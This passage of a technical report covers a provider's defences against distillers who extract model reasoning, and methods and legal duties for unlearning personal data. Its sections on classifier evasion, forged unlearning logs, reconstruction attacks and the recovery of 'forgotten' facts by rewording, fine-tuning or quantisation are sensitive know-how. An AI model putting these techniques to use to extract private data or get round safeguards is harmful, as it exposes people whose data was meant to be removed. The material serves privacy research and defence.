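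On the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every account that uses the API. On four slightly older models, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, so a distiller with older accounts can still edit conversations on those models. On several models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use that block, so a banned distiller cannot continue using the same transcripts from a new account. This rule also protects privacy, because a customer's leaked transcript no longer exposes private details in the reasoning.

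Anthropic has added two more layers of defence, according to 许. Classifiers detect and block attempts to extract reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language. Accounts with repeated attempts get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

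Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, claims on "early evidence" that these methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The figure does not cover final answers, which distillers can still collect and train on. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so measured extraction would fall if a campaign learned to evade the classifiers. A 90% cut in data also need not reduce what the student model learns by 90%. Testing that would require training student models on the data distillers can still obtain, and repeating the test as distillers adapt.

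The restrictions also affect honest developers. Many programs shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary, and others change the available tools halfway through, both of which can now cause errors. A developer can choose to have the affected blocks dropped instead, but Anthropic warns that the model may then produce many more tokens, for which the developer pays. Anthropic puts the classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1%. A company that sends a million honest requests a month could still have up to 1,000 of them blocked, and would have to pay for them.

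The US agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the harvested data less useful. This would in effect poison the distiller's training data. The agencies report that distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would probably have no such checks, and would get worse answers without an error message to explain why.

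Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue, from trillions of tokens of paid traffic, by turning distillers away. Other providers have the same financial reason to let distillers in. If they do, distillers can move to a less protected model, so Anthropic is urging its competitors to adopt similar defences.

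## What it means to remove data from a trained model

Query limits and filters change what users see but leave the model's weights unchanged. If a patient asks a hospital to delete a record it has already used to train a model, the hospital can erase the file in seconds, but removing the record's influence from the weights, which is the aim of machine unlearning, is much harder.

### The right to erasure

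Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, obliges an organisation to erase someone's personal data in certain cases, such as when the person withdraws the consent the organisation relied on or when the organisation processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions include freedom of expression and legal claims. The organisation normally has a month to respond to a request. Google received nearly 3.2 million requests to remove links from its search results in five years, according to *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020).

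The GDPR has no specific rule for trained models. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed them in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. The Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could obtain personal data about the people in the training set, from the weights or through queries, by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Authorities judge this case by case, and they can order a developer who trained a model unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model. The Board mentions unlearning as a way to deal with complaints about memorised data but sets no standard for it.

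In February 2025 the French data protection authority, CNIL, accepted that the cost or difficulty of changing a model can sometimes justify refusing a request. Enforcement is also unsettled. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), reports that Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over its handling of personal data, but that a court set the fine aside after the company challenged it.

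### Exact unlearning

Training involves chance, so training twice on the same data usually gives two different models. A definition of unlearning therefore has to compare probability distributions over models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) requires the distribution of models after a deletion to be identical to that of models trained without the deleted record, a standard called exact unlearning. Retraining from scratch meets this standard, but a hospital could hardly retrain a large model every time a patient withdraws their data.

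Their method, called SISA training, reduces the amount of retraining by confining each record to a small part of the system.

1. Divide the training data at random into, say, 20 parts, called shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. To classify a new input, run it through all 20 models and take the majority vote.
4. When someone asks for a deletion, remove the record from its shard and retrain only that shard's model.

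With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining on 5% of the data. Further deletions soon affect most of the shards. Each random deletion misses a given shard with a probability of 95%, so 20 deletions all miss it with a probability of 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. The other 64% of the shards need retraining. In general, with S shards and K deletions handled together, the expected share is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}$$

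Handling each deletion as it arrives takes more work, because the same shard may need retraining several times.

| Deletions | Retraining if handled together | Retraining if handled one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% of the data | 5% of the data |
| 5 | 23% | 25% |
| 20 | 64% | 100% |
| 60 | 95% | 300% |

A company can therefore save work by handling deletion requests in batches, but the GDPR limits how long it can wait. Based on figures published by Google, Bourtoule and colleagues expect about one request for every million records. A company with ten million records would have about ten deletions to handle, which would affect 40% of the shards.

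Dividing each shard into slices reduces retraining time further. The developer adds the slices to the training data one at a time and saves the model's weights before each addition. When a record is deleted, training can restart from the weights saved just before its slice was added. For a single deletion, this makes retraining up to 1.5 times as fast on average.

Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into 20 shards of 50 slices each and trained a separate model on each shard. Unlearning was 4.6 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from a set of shopping histories, and 2.5 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, unlearning was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the share of images with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 points,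 from about 93%. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,280 images each, so each of the 20 models was trained on only about 64 images per class. Rare cases probably suffer most, because when a single record holds all the information about its kind, 19 of the 20 models are trained without it and can outvote the one trained on it.

A developer can avoid most of this loss by first training one model on public data, then using shards only to train on private data. With ten shards, this reduced the loss on CIFAR-100 to about four points. However, it works only if nobody asks to have public data deleted, and much of the personal information in language models comes from public web pages.

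SISA's exactness also depends on how people choose what to delete. According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee holds if deletion requests do not depend on the models the developer has published. In practice, requests may well depend on those models, for instance when people ask for deletion because they found that a model reveals their data. The paper also proves a guarantee for such requests if the developer draws each shard independently of the others instead of dividing the data once.

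### Certified removal

Approximate unlearning changes the trained model directly so that it resembles one retrained without the deleted record. Even if its weights are close to those of the retrained model, a small difference can still reveal the deleted record. Suppose a classifier has one weight for every surname, and a surname that never occurs in training keeps a weight of exactly 0. If only one patient has the surname Featherstonehaugh, and the hospital deletes that patient's record by reducing the weight from 3 to 0.01, the weights are very close to those of a model trained without the record. But anyone who sees the 0.01 knows that the patient was in the data.

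Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, therefore borrowed the form of differential privacy. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, x the record to remove, and M the removal procedure, which may use the trained model, the data and the record. M achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every dataset D, every record x in it and every set S of possible models,

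$$\Pr[M(A(D), D, x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus x) \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. With ε and δ both 0, this is exact unlearning. Otherwise it limits how well anyone can tell a model that has unlearned a record from one that never had it, just as differential privacy limits membership inference.

Their removal procedure works for linear classifiers such as logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point. At that point the gradients of all the records, together with a penalty on large weights, add up to zero. Taking a record out leaves its gradient Δ unbalanced. The procedure then estimates the new lowest point from the curvature H of the loss on the remaining records:

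$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + H^{-1} \Delta$$

For least-squares regression, this gives exactly the retrained model. For logistic regression, it leaves a small error that could reveal the removed record, so the developer hides the error by adding a random term to the loss before training. These errors add up over successive removals, and once they exceed what the random term can hide, the developer has to retrain.

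Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on a million photographs of scenes. Preparing it for removals at ε = 1 lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. It could then handle over 10,000 removals before it needed retraining. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. But the classifier was only the last layer of a larger network that others had already trained on a billion Instagram images, and the certificate does not cover the people in those images.

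Certificates for whole neural networks are newer, because the loss of a neural network has many low points and a deletion may move training from one to another. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested several unlearning methods much as auditors test differential privacy. They trained a network on most of CIFAR-100 plus a random half of 4,500 candidate images, then unlearned that half. They then tried to identify from the final model which candidates it had trained on, which they could have done no better than chance if the unlearning had worked.

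Methods without a certificate did badly on these photographs. Further training on the retained images alone, for example, gave an ε of at least 81.5. The worst result, at least 142.5, came from a method whose certificate requires the loss to have a single low point, a condition the network's loss did not meet. These figures cover all 2,250 deleted images together, so they are not comparable to an ε per record.

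Two methods with valid certificates passed a version of the audit that used larger groups of images, but a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. For one of them, the audit measured an ε of about 0 even when the guarantee was ε = 100,000, which is too weak to be meaningful. Either the method works much better than its proof guarantees or the audit could not detect the leak. Koloskova and Koyejo also helped to develop that method.

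### Differential privacy as unlearning in advance

A differentially private model satisfies the definition of certified removal for one record even if the developer does nothing. If M leaves the model unchanged, the inequality above becomes the definition of differential privacy for two datasets that differ by x. VaultGemma, with ε = 2 per sequence, therefore meets the standard at ε = 2 for any single deleted sequence.

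Group privacy applies to multiple deletions, so a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per record weakens to ε = 10 after 100 deletions. A developer who expects ten deletions and wants a total ε of 0.1 has to train at ε = 0.01. When Guo and colleagues tried this on photographs of house numbers, the network classified only 22.7% of them correctly. Accuracy was 71.2% at about the same total ε when they instead trained most of the network privately and used their removal procedure for the last layer.

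Bourtoule and colleagues object that a deleted record should have no influence, while differential privacy only keeps its influence small. The European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity is less strict, because it allows an insignificant chance of obtaining someone's data. A model with a small ε per person might pass that test. If it does, the developer should not have to change the model when someone asks for erasure, but would still have to delete the stored record.

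### Facts, refusals and copies

Both definitions apply to records, but people usually want to remove a fact. If the company's locker code appears in 20 staff emails and the company exactly unlearns one of them, the model may still give out the code, because a model retrained on the other 19 would too. The unlearning meets the definition but leaves the code no safer.

To protect the code, the company has to put all 20 emails in the forget set. For other requests, it is unclear what belongs in the set. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the example of a request to forget Stephen King, which might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussions of the films.

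A developer may instead train the model to refuse questions about the deleted material, but the weights may still encode it. In the experiments on copyrighted books described earlier, fine-tuning on an author's novels undid an open Llama model's refusals. A refusal can also reveal that data was deleted. If a chatbot declines to discuss one private citizen but says it has no information about all the others, users can guess who requested deletion.

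Because of this, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a review of 187 papers, that testers should also measure how easily supposedly unlearned information can be recovered from a model. They used three methods to unlearn one class of CIFAR-10 images, then tried to restore the model's ability to recognise that class by making small changes to the weights. Only the model unlearned by fine-tuning behaved much like a retrained one. Yet fine-tuning on the retained images was among the methods that failed the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues. The datasets and procedures differ, but a method can evidently pass one reasonable test and fail another. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a certificate limits how much anyone can recover through small changes to the weights, a guarantee that no heuristic method provides.

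Deleting a record from a model does not change existing copies of that model. If a competitor has distilled the model, the distilled version keeps whatever it learned from the original's answers. If the developer released the weights, users keep the versions they downloaded. With SISA, the developer also has to delete the intermediate weights saved after training first used the record.

The rest of the service may hold copies too. Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, and some store past conversations. Xu and colleagues list search indexes, caches, stored memories and records of an agent's past actions as places where deleted information can survive. A hospital could retrain its model perfectly and its chatbot could still quote the patient's letter from a search index. The hospital could also undo the deletion by later training the model on old conversation logs that mention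 the patient. Xu and colleagues therefore want developers to trace every copy and test again after each update.

Under the GDPR, an organisation that has made personal data public and has to erase it must also take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing the data. Those others may still be unable to remove it from their models.

### Why weights cannot prove a deletion

Someone who asks for a deletion may want proof that it happened. The finished model is not proof, because two different datasets can lead to the same weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks, nobody can tell from the castle whose brick was used.

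Different records can produce the same weights, because each training step uses only the average gradient of a batch. Suppose two records would change a weight by 1 and 3, while two others would each change it by 2. Both pairs average 2, so they produce the same new weight.

A training log can't prove that a record was removed from a model, because the owner can forge the log without changing the model. The owner finds every batch in the original log that contained the record and replaces each one with a batch from the remaining data that has nearly the same average gradient. An inspector who recomputes every step will get the recorded weights, apart from small differences like those between one computer and another. Thudi and colleagues forged logs in this way for standard models and datasets.

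Thudi and colleagues conclude that approximate unlearning is ill-defined. Their argument is convincing against definitions that compare two sets of weights, but weaker against certified removal, which compares how likely two procedures are to produce each model. As with differential privacy, the guarantee applies to the procedure, so someone has to check that the model's owner ran it. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, a family of cryptographic methods for proving that a computer ran a particular program.

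A test of the finished model can still show that a deletion failed. If the deleted record contained a random nine-digit number that appears nowhere else in the data, and the model completes that number, the record still influences the model. If it does not, the record may be gone, or the tester may have used the wrong prompt.

### How a deletion can expose the deleted record

Even a perfect deletion can harm the person who asked for it. Anyone with access to the model before and after the deletion can compare the two versions to try to infer the deleted data, much as the employee in the earlier example compared two averages to find the finance director's salary.

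*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this can reveal about a person when the model is a linear regression. Suppose a hospital publishes a formula that predicts length of stay from a constant, the patient's age and their blood pressure. Age and blood pressure are uncorrelated, and the hospital measures both in standard deviations from the average. One patient asks the hospital to delete their data, and the hospital retrains from scratch. The constant falls by 0.002 and the weight for age by 0.003, while the weight for blood pressure rises by 0.001.

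These changes are proportional to the patient's own values, with the constant counting as 1. Dividing them by 0.002, the change in the constant, gives 1.5 for age and −0.5 for blood pressure. The attacker now knows that the patient's age is 1.5 standard deviations above the average and their blood pressure half a standard deviation below it.

With correlated inputs, the attacker has to correct for the correlations first. In symbols, with x for the deleted record's inputs, C for a table of how the inputs vary together, and α for an unknown number,

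$$C\,(w_{\text{before}} - w_{\text{after}}) = \alpha x$$

The attacker can estimate C from public data about similar people and then find α from the constant, without any of the training data. Bertran and colleagues extended the attack to simple image classifiers and reconstructed recognisable CIFAR-10 photographs. Ordinary membership inference against a linear model of people's incomes had done little better than guessing, so for models like these, deletion creates most of the risk.

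The attack needs both sets of weights, but Chen and colleagues showed that query access is enough for membership inference. Their attacker records the model's confidences before and after an update and trains a classifier to recognise the changes that a deletion causes. They measured success by the chance that the attack ranks a random deleted record above a random record that was never in the data. Against one decision tree, an ordinary attack on the original model scored about 50%, no better than chance, while comparing the two models scored 89%. The comparison also worked when the owner deleted several records together or added new ones at the same time.

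Deletion may also affect people who did not ask for it. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that an attacker who can query the models from before and after deletion identifies the remaining training records much better than existing attacks on either model alone. This result is expected under composition, because the owner has now used those records in two published models.

Chen and colleagues found that their attack failed when the model returned only labels, but still worked when it returned only the highest confidence score. Returning only labels may not protect for long, since Choquette-Choo and colleagues matched confidence-based attacks on a single model by making thousands of label queries.

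Differential privacy puts a firmer limit on what an attacker can learn by comparing the models from before and after a deletion. If the hospital trains both models with differential privacy and retrains on a fixed schedule, the later model does not depend on the deleted record, so the attacker learns no more about that record than the first model's ε allows. For records used to train both models, the limit is the sum of the two ε values.

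### Evidence for the person who asked

Anyone who wants proof that data was deleted looks for a visible change in the model, and so do attackers. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, try to give the provider evidence of a deletion without helping attackers. They propose auditability as a fourth test of unlearning, alongside forgetting the deleted data, keeping the model's other abilities and resisting membership inference.

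The provider measures how much less probable a text is under the unlearned model than under the original. The deletion counts as auditable if this drop is much larger for deleted texts than for retained ones. None of the eleven methods tried on language models passed all four tests.

The remedy has two stages. Where the gap is too small, further training widens it until the average token of a deleted text is about 400 times less likely than before. To hide the gap from users, the service then drafts each answer with the original model, compares the draft's probability under both models, and rejects the draft if the gap is too large. In the experiments, this improved the average scores on all four tests.

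However, the score is weak evidence of erasure. The provider computes it, so the person who requested deletion has to trust the provider. A large gap shows that the model now gives the text a low probability. Suppression would have the same effect, and a model retrained without the text might give it a higher probability. The service also keeps using the original model, whose weights still contain the deleted data.

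The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing the results of the unlearning procedure with what retraining would give. But it requires training and unlearning many times, which is impractical for a large language model. It also tests the method in general, so it cannot show whether a company carried out a particular person's request.

### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers on language models overuse the term "machine unlearning". They want to reserve it for removing a precisely specified forget set so that the model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without it. Much of what researchers now call unlearning has a different aim, and they suggest calling it by other names:

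- suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely;
- obfuscation, which scrambles the model's internal handling of a topic;
- editing, which replaces one answer with another;
- refusal, which trains the model to decline;
- filtering, which leaves the weights alone and blocks text as the model produces it.

They object that the shared name leads researchers to use the wrong tests. Many papers count unlearning as successful if the model no longer gives the reference answer, so a model that refuses every question would get a perfect score. A model retrained without the removed data might still answer some of the questions correctly, by using other sources or by reasoning. Some researchers have used the TOFU test without comparing their model with a retrained one, although the test was built around that comparison.

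Tests of this kind can also miss skills that a model gained from the deleted data. Suppose a company trained a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and must now make it unlearn them. The model may stop reproducing the solutions but still solve similar problems because of what it learned from them. Under the strict definition, the company has succeeded only if a model retrained without the solutions would be equally good at mathematics.

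The strict definition is hard to apply to large language models because developers can seldom afford to retrain one for comparison. It also fits some requests badly. Xu and colleagues note that a request may concern a fact or ability that came from unknown records, so there may be no forget set to specify. If a chatbot gives out someone's home address, reliable suppression may satisfy that person, and exact unlearning of one web page would help little if ten others contain the address.

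Yoon and colleagues ask researchers to state which guarantee they claim and to test for it, without denying that suppression and refusal are useful. The difference between guarantees matters most when a company answers a legal request, because if it has only trained its model to refuse, it still holds whatever the weights encode.

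## Whether unlearning removes private information from language models

Exact unlearning requires too much retraining for a large language model, and certified removal has so far worked mainly for much simpler models. Developers therefore usually try to remove private information from a language model by fine-tuning it until it stops giving the information out. These methods are not proven to remove the information, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

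### Training in reverse

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, raises the model's loss on the records to be forgotten (the forget set), whereas ordinary training lowers the loss on each record. If the forget set contains the sentence "Ms Okoro's number is 555 0142", each step adjusts the weights to make that sentence less probable. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace the method to Jang and co-workers and call it notoriously unstable in large models.

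Gradient ascent, which unlearns a private number by raising the model's loss on it, is unstable because the loss has no upper limit. The loss is 4.6 when the model gives the number a probability of 1%, and 13.8 when the probability is one in a million. The training program can keep raising the loss long after the model has become very unlikely to produce the number. As it does, it changes weights that the model also needs for ordinary language, and the model may end up producing gibberish.

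Developers therefore add a penalty for damage to the retain set. With F for the forget set, R for the retain set and ℓ for the loss on a text s, the program looks for weights w that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{s \in F} \ell(s; w) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{s \in R} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{w}\bigr)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original model. If the original gave "Paris" a 90% probability after "the capital of France is", the penalty grows as that probability falls in the new model. The developer chooses λ, the weight on this penalty.

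Wu and Zhou (2026) point out in *Unlearning What Matters* that gradient ascent also does damage by suppressing words that are not private. In the sentence about Ms Okoro, only the digits are private, but gradient ascent makes the words "number is" less probable too. Their method concentrates on the tokens whose prediction depends most on the fact to be forgotten, and in their tests it preserved more of the model's other abilities.

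Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows the collapse by comparing the model with its original version. Let r be the probability of a forget-set answer under the new model, divided by its probability under the original. NPO minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where β is a setting. Each step then pushes the answer down with a force of 2r<sup>β</sup>/(1 + r<sup>β</sup>), relative to gradient ascent. At the start r is 1 and the force is the same. With β = 0.5, the force falls to 18% once the answer is 100 times less likely than before, and to 2% once it is 10,000 times less likely. The training program therefore largely leaves an answer alone after suppressing it. As β approaches 0 the force stays at 1, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

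The experiments below include two variants of NPO. SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for answer length, and AltPO adds a reward for plausible alternative answers.

### Scrambling, refusing and prompting

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal state instead of its answers. As a language model processes a text, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which the next layer uses. RMU picks one layer and fine-tunes the model so that texts from the forget set produce meaningless numbers there. With h for the representation, u for a fixed random direction, and c and α for settings, it minimises

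$$\lVert h_{\text{new}}(s_F) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(s_R) - h_{\text{old}}(s_R) \rVert^2$$

where s<sub>F</sub> is a text to forget and s<sub>R</sub> a text to retain. The first term pulls the representation of a private text towards the random direction, and the second keeps the representations of other texts where they were.

Other developers fine-tune a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set, or change only the prompt and leave the weights as they are. In-context unlearning (ICUL) puts examples before the user's question, including one that gives a wrong answer about the private fact. Soft prompting for unlearning (SPUL) adds a few trained lists of numbers that steer the model away from the fact. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, observe that prompt-based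 methods remove nothing, because they leave the original model intact. Anyone who has the weights can run it without the added prompt.

### Two hundred invented authors

A fair test of unlearning needs facts that the model can have learned from only one source. The TOFU benchmark (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) provides 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers about details such as their birthplace, parents and prizes. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and compare it with a model trained only on the others.

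The comparison uses the truth ratio, which is the probability the model gives to false answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded true answer. For example, if an author's father was a florist, a false answer might be "a baker". A model that was not trained on information about the author should give the true and false answers about the same probability, so its ratio should be near 1, whereas a model that has learned the answer gives a low ratio.

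The forget-quality score is the p-value of a statistical test of whether the two models' truth ratios come from the same distribution. A score near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference, and researchers would usually take a score below 0.05 as evidence of one. With only two authors, the test has 40 questions, so it can miss a substantial difference. The score also depends only on the probability the model assigns to certain fixed sentences after a plain question, so it does not measure what the model would write if someone asked in another way.

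### High scores and recovered facts

In August 2026 researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested what the score misses. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, applied six methods to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with about three billion weights, after fine-tuning it on TOFU. Microsoft Research publicised the results on 30 November in the blog post *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

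They attacked the four methods that change the weights. A second language model wrote questions about the two authors the model was meant to forget, and reworded those that failed. The questions came in eight styles, so each method was tested on 320 cases. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and the recovery rate is the share of cases that scored above 0.2.

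| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Recovery rate, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL (prompt only) | 0.266 | 0.001 | – |
| ICUL (prompt only) | 0.405 | 0.006 | – |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

The three methods with forget quality above 0.9 lowered the recovery rate by only 12 to 15 percentage points. The most direct style of question was enough to recover 77.5% to 82.5%. Multiple-choice questions recovered the least, at 45% to 70%. When Gupta and colleagues translated plain questions into seven other languages, only 2.95% of the replies revealed the answer, but their word-overlap measure may miss correct answers in other languages.

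The two prompt-based methods score low partly because the test uses more questions when more authors are forgotten. Both scores fall steeply as the number of forgotten authors rises from 2 to 20, which Gupta and colleagues read as the methods breaking down. But the number of questions also rises from 40 to 400, which makes the same difference between two models easier to detect, so the scores would fall even if the methods worked equally well on each author.

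The recovery rates are probably too high, though nobody can tell by how much. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and found that the judge was wrong about three. In one, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. The judge scored this reply 0.739, perhaps because it had the same form as the true answer. The study also gives no recovery rate for a model that was not trained on the two authors, which would sometimes guess correctly. In one of the study's examples, a model named Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Al-Kuwaiti.

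Other recoveries are hard to explain as guesses. The AltPO model knew that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt, and the NPO model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. If guessing explained most of the results, the same easy questions should also have leaked under every method, but the judge's scores for different methods barely correlated. (Random errors by the judge would weaken the correlation too.)

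The study shows that a model can pass the standard test and still give out the facts. Its results don't provide a rate for commercial systems, because it covers one small model and two authors. A larger model with more safety training might refuse more of the questions, but real personal details may appear in many documents and wordings, which makes them harder to remove. Research listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, suggests that tests on facts taught by fine-tuning may overestimate how well unlearning holds up for facts learned in pretraining.

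### Recovery by further training

Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further. If the model then produces facts it was supposed to forget, they may have remained in the weights, or the new training may have taught them. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues found that some tests introduce substantial new information and that results vary widely between tasks. Evaluators can help distinguish the two explanations by giving the same training to a model that never saw the facts.

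In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) included such a model in a test of 19 methods. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron that a US regulator had made public. They then tried to make the model unlearn private details such as email addresses, using only a fifth of the records because a developer can rarely find every private record in a large dataset. The table shows the share of details in that fifth that they recovered by asking the model directly, by adding examples to the prompt, and by training the model further on 50 records. The last column scores the model's answers to questions about the news.

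| Model | Direct question | With examples | After further training | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| Trained to prefer "I don't know" (DPO) | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| Random labels | 12.3% | 37.3% | 65.9% | 29.3 |
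| RMU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

Gradient ascent and NPO almost stopped the model from answering direct questions, but further training brought back more than half of the details. The retrained model recovered 13%, presumably because work email addresses follow patterns that a model can learn from 50 examples. The NPO model recovered 44 percentage points more than that, which is good evidence that the details had remained in its weights. The comparison is less exact for gradient ascent and RMU, because they had ten passes of further training and the retrained model had three.

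Few methods did much better. When Chen and colleagues used half of the records for unlearning, recovery fell to 31% for gradient ascent but stayed at 57% for NPO. On a part of TOFU containing authors' birthplaces and dates of birth, further training recovered 26% of the details after gradient ascent and 38% after NPO, compared with 2% for a retrained model. The low figure for the retrained model makes it unlikely that the further training had taught the unlearned models these details again.

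RMU resisted recovery best by a wide margin, but its score on the news fell by more than two-thirds, even though the news was in the retain set. This damage may partly explain its resistance, since a model that can hardly answer any questions will also output few email addresses. Chen and colleagues constrained the representations in several layers instead of one, which reduced recovery to about 30% with much less damage.

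Standard benchmarks can miss such damage. After unlearning with RMU, a model's score on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, fell only from 52.6 to 50.5. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found that unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies in up to 98.7% of test cases that the original model could answer.

Newer methods aim to slow recovery. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tested one called LOCUS using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biological knowledge. After 25 steps of further training, a Qwen model with eight billion weights answered 44.5% correctly if it had been unlearned with LOCUS, compared with 61% if it had been unlearned with gradient ascent. It is unknown whether LOCUS would work as well on telephone numbers, because private details are isolated facts, unlike knowledge of biology.

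### Postcodes that were too unlikely

Hu and colleagues tested whether someone who can see a model's token probabilities could recover unlearned facts without further training. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B until the models had memorised every detail. They then made the models unlearn one kind of detail for a few people at a time.

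After gradient ascent with the KL penalty, the DeepSeek model answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with nonsense, which gave it a perfect score for forgetting. Hu and colleagues still recovered almost 97% of the postcodes' characters from the model's probabilities, because gradient ascent had made the correct letters and digits so improbable that they stood out. The same procedure recovered nothing from a model that had never seen the postcodes, so the information must have come from the weights. The forget set held only five people's postcodes, so the 97% amounts to about 29 of 30 characters.

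Training the model to say "I don't know" was hardly better. It appeared to hide 82% of the information about years of birth, but only 3% remained hidden once Hu and colleagues looked at the model's probabilities. NPO resisted best, probably because it stops lowering an answer's probability before the answer becomes conspicuous, but it had also hidden less to begin with (55% for years of birth). Hu and colleagues found that some information about postcodes had survived NPO, since the closest guess in a list of the model's likeliest postcodes was nearer to the truth than the closest in an equally long list of random guesses.

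These attacks require the model's weights or detailed probabilities, and knowledge of what a postcode looks like. A user who sees only the text of a chatbot's replies could not carry them out directly.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often compress a model before release so that it needs less memory. A common 4-bit format rounds every weight to one of 16 values within its block. This rounding can accidentally undo unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that Zhang and co-workers, in work presented in 2025, recovered up to 83% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge this way.

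Compressing a model by rounding its weights can undo unlearning, because unlearning often changes each weight very little. *Forgetting That Sticks* estimates changes of about 0.000001 for an eight-billion-weight Llama model, while neighbouring values in the 4-bit format are about 0.00084 apart. Only about one weight in 840 would then round to a different value. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that the update to a weight is lost entirely if the weight rounds to the same value before and after unlearning. If that happens to nearly all the weights, the compressed model is nearly identical to a compressed copy of the original.

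A developer who tests the full-precision model but releases the compressed one has therefore not tested the model that people will use. *DurableUn* (2026) raises the same problem for regulators, who might certify a model at full precision while the company runs it at 4 bits.

It seems possible to stop compression, which rounds a model's weights, from undoing unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* proposes making every change to a weight large enough to survive the rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its own method on news articles and books. After compression, the model's score for word-for-word recall of the forgotten news rose from 1.1 to 5.8 and its score for knowledge of the news rose from 19 to 29, while both scores for the books fell slightly.

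Compression may also matter less for private details than for general knowledge. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, compression alone recovered little, although it made their other attacks more effective. They had fine-tuned the models on a small set of invented people, and the weights may well have changed by a different amount than in earlier studies.

### Where unlearning does well

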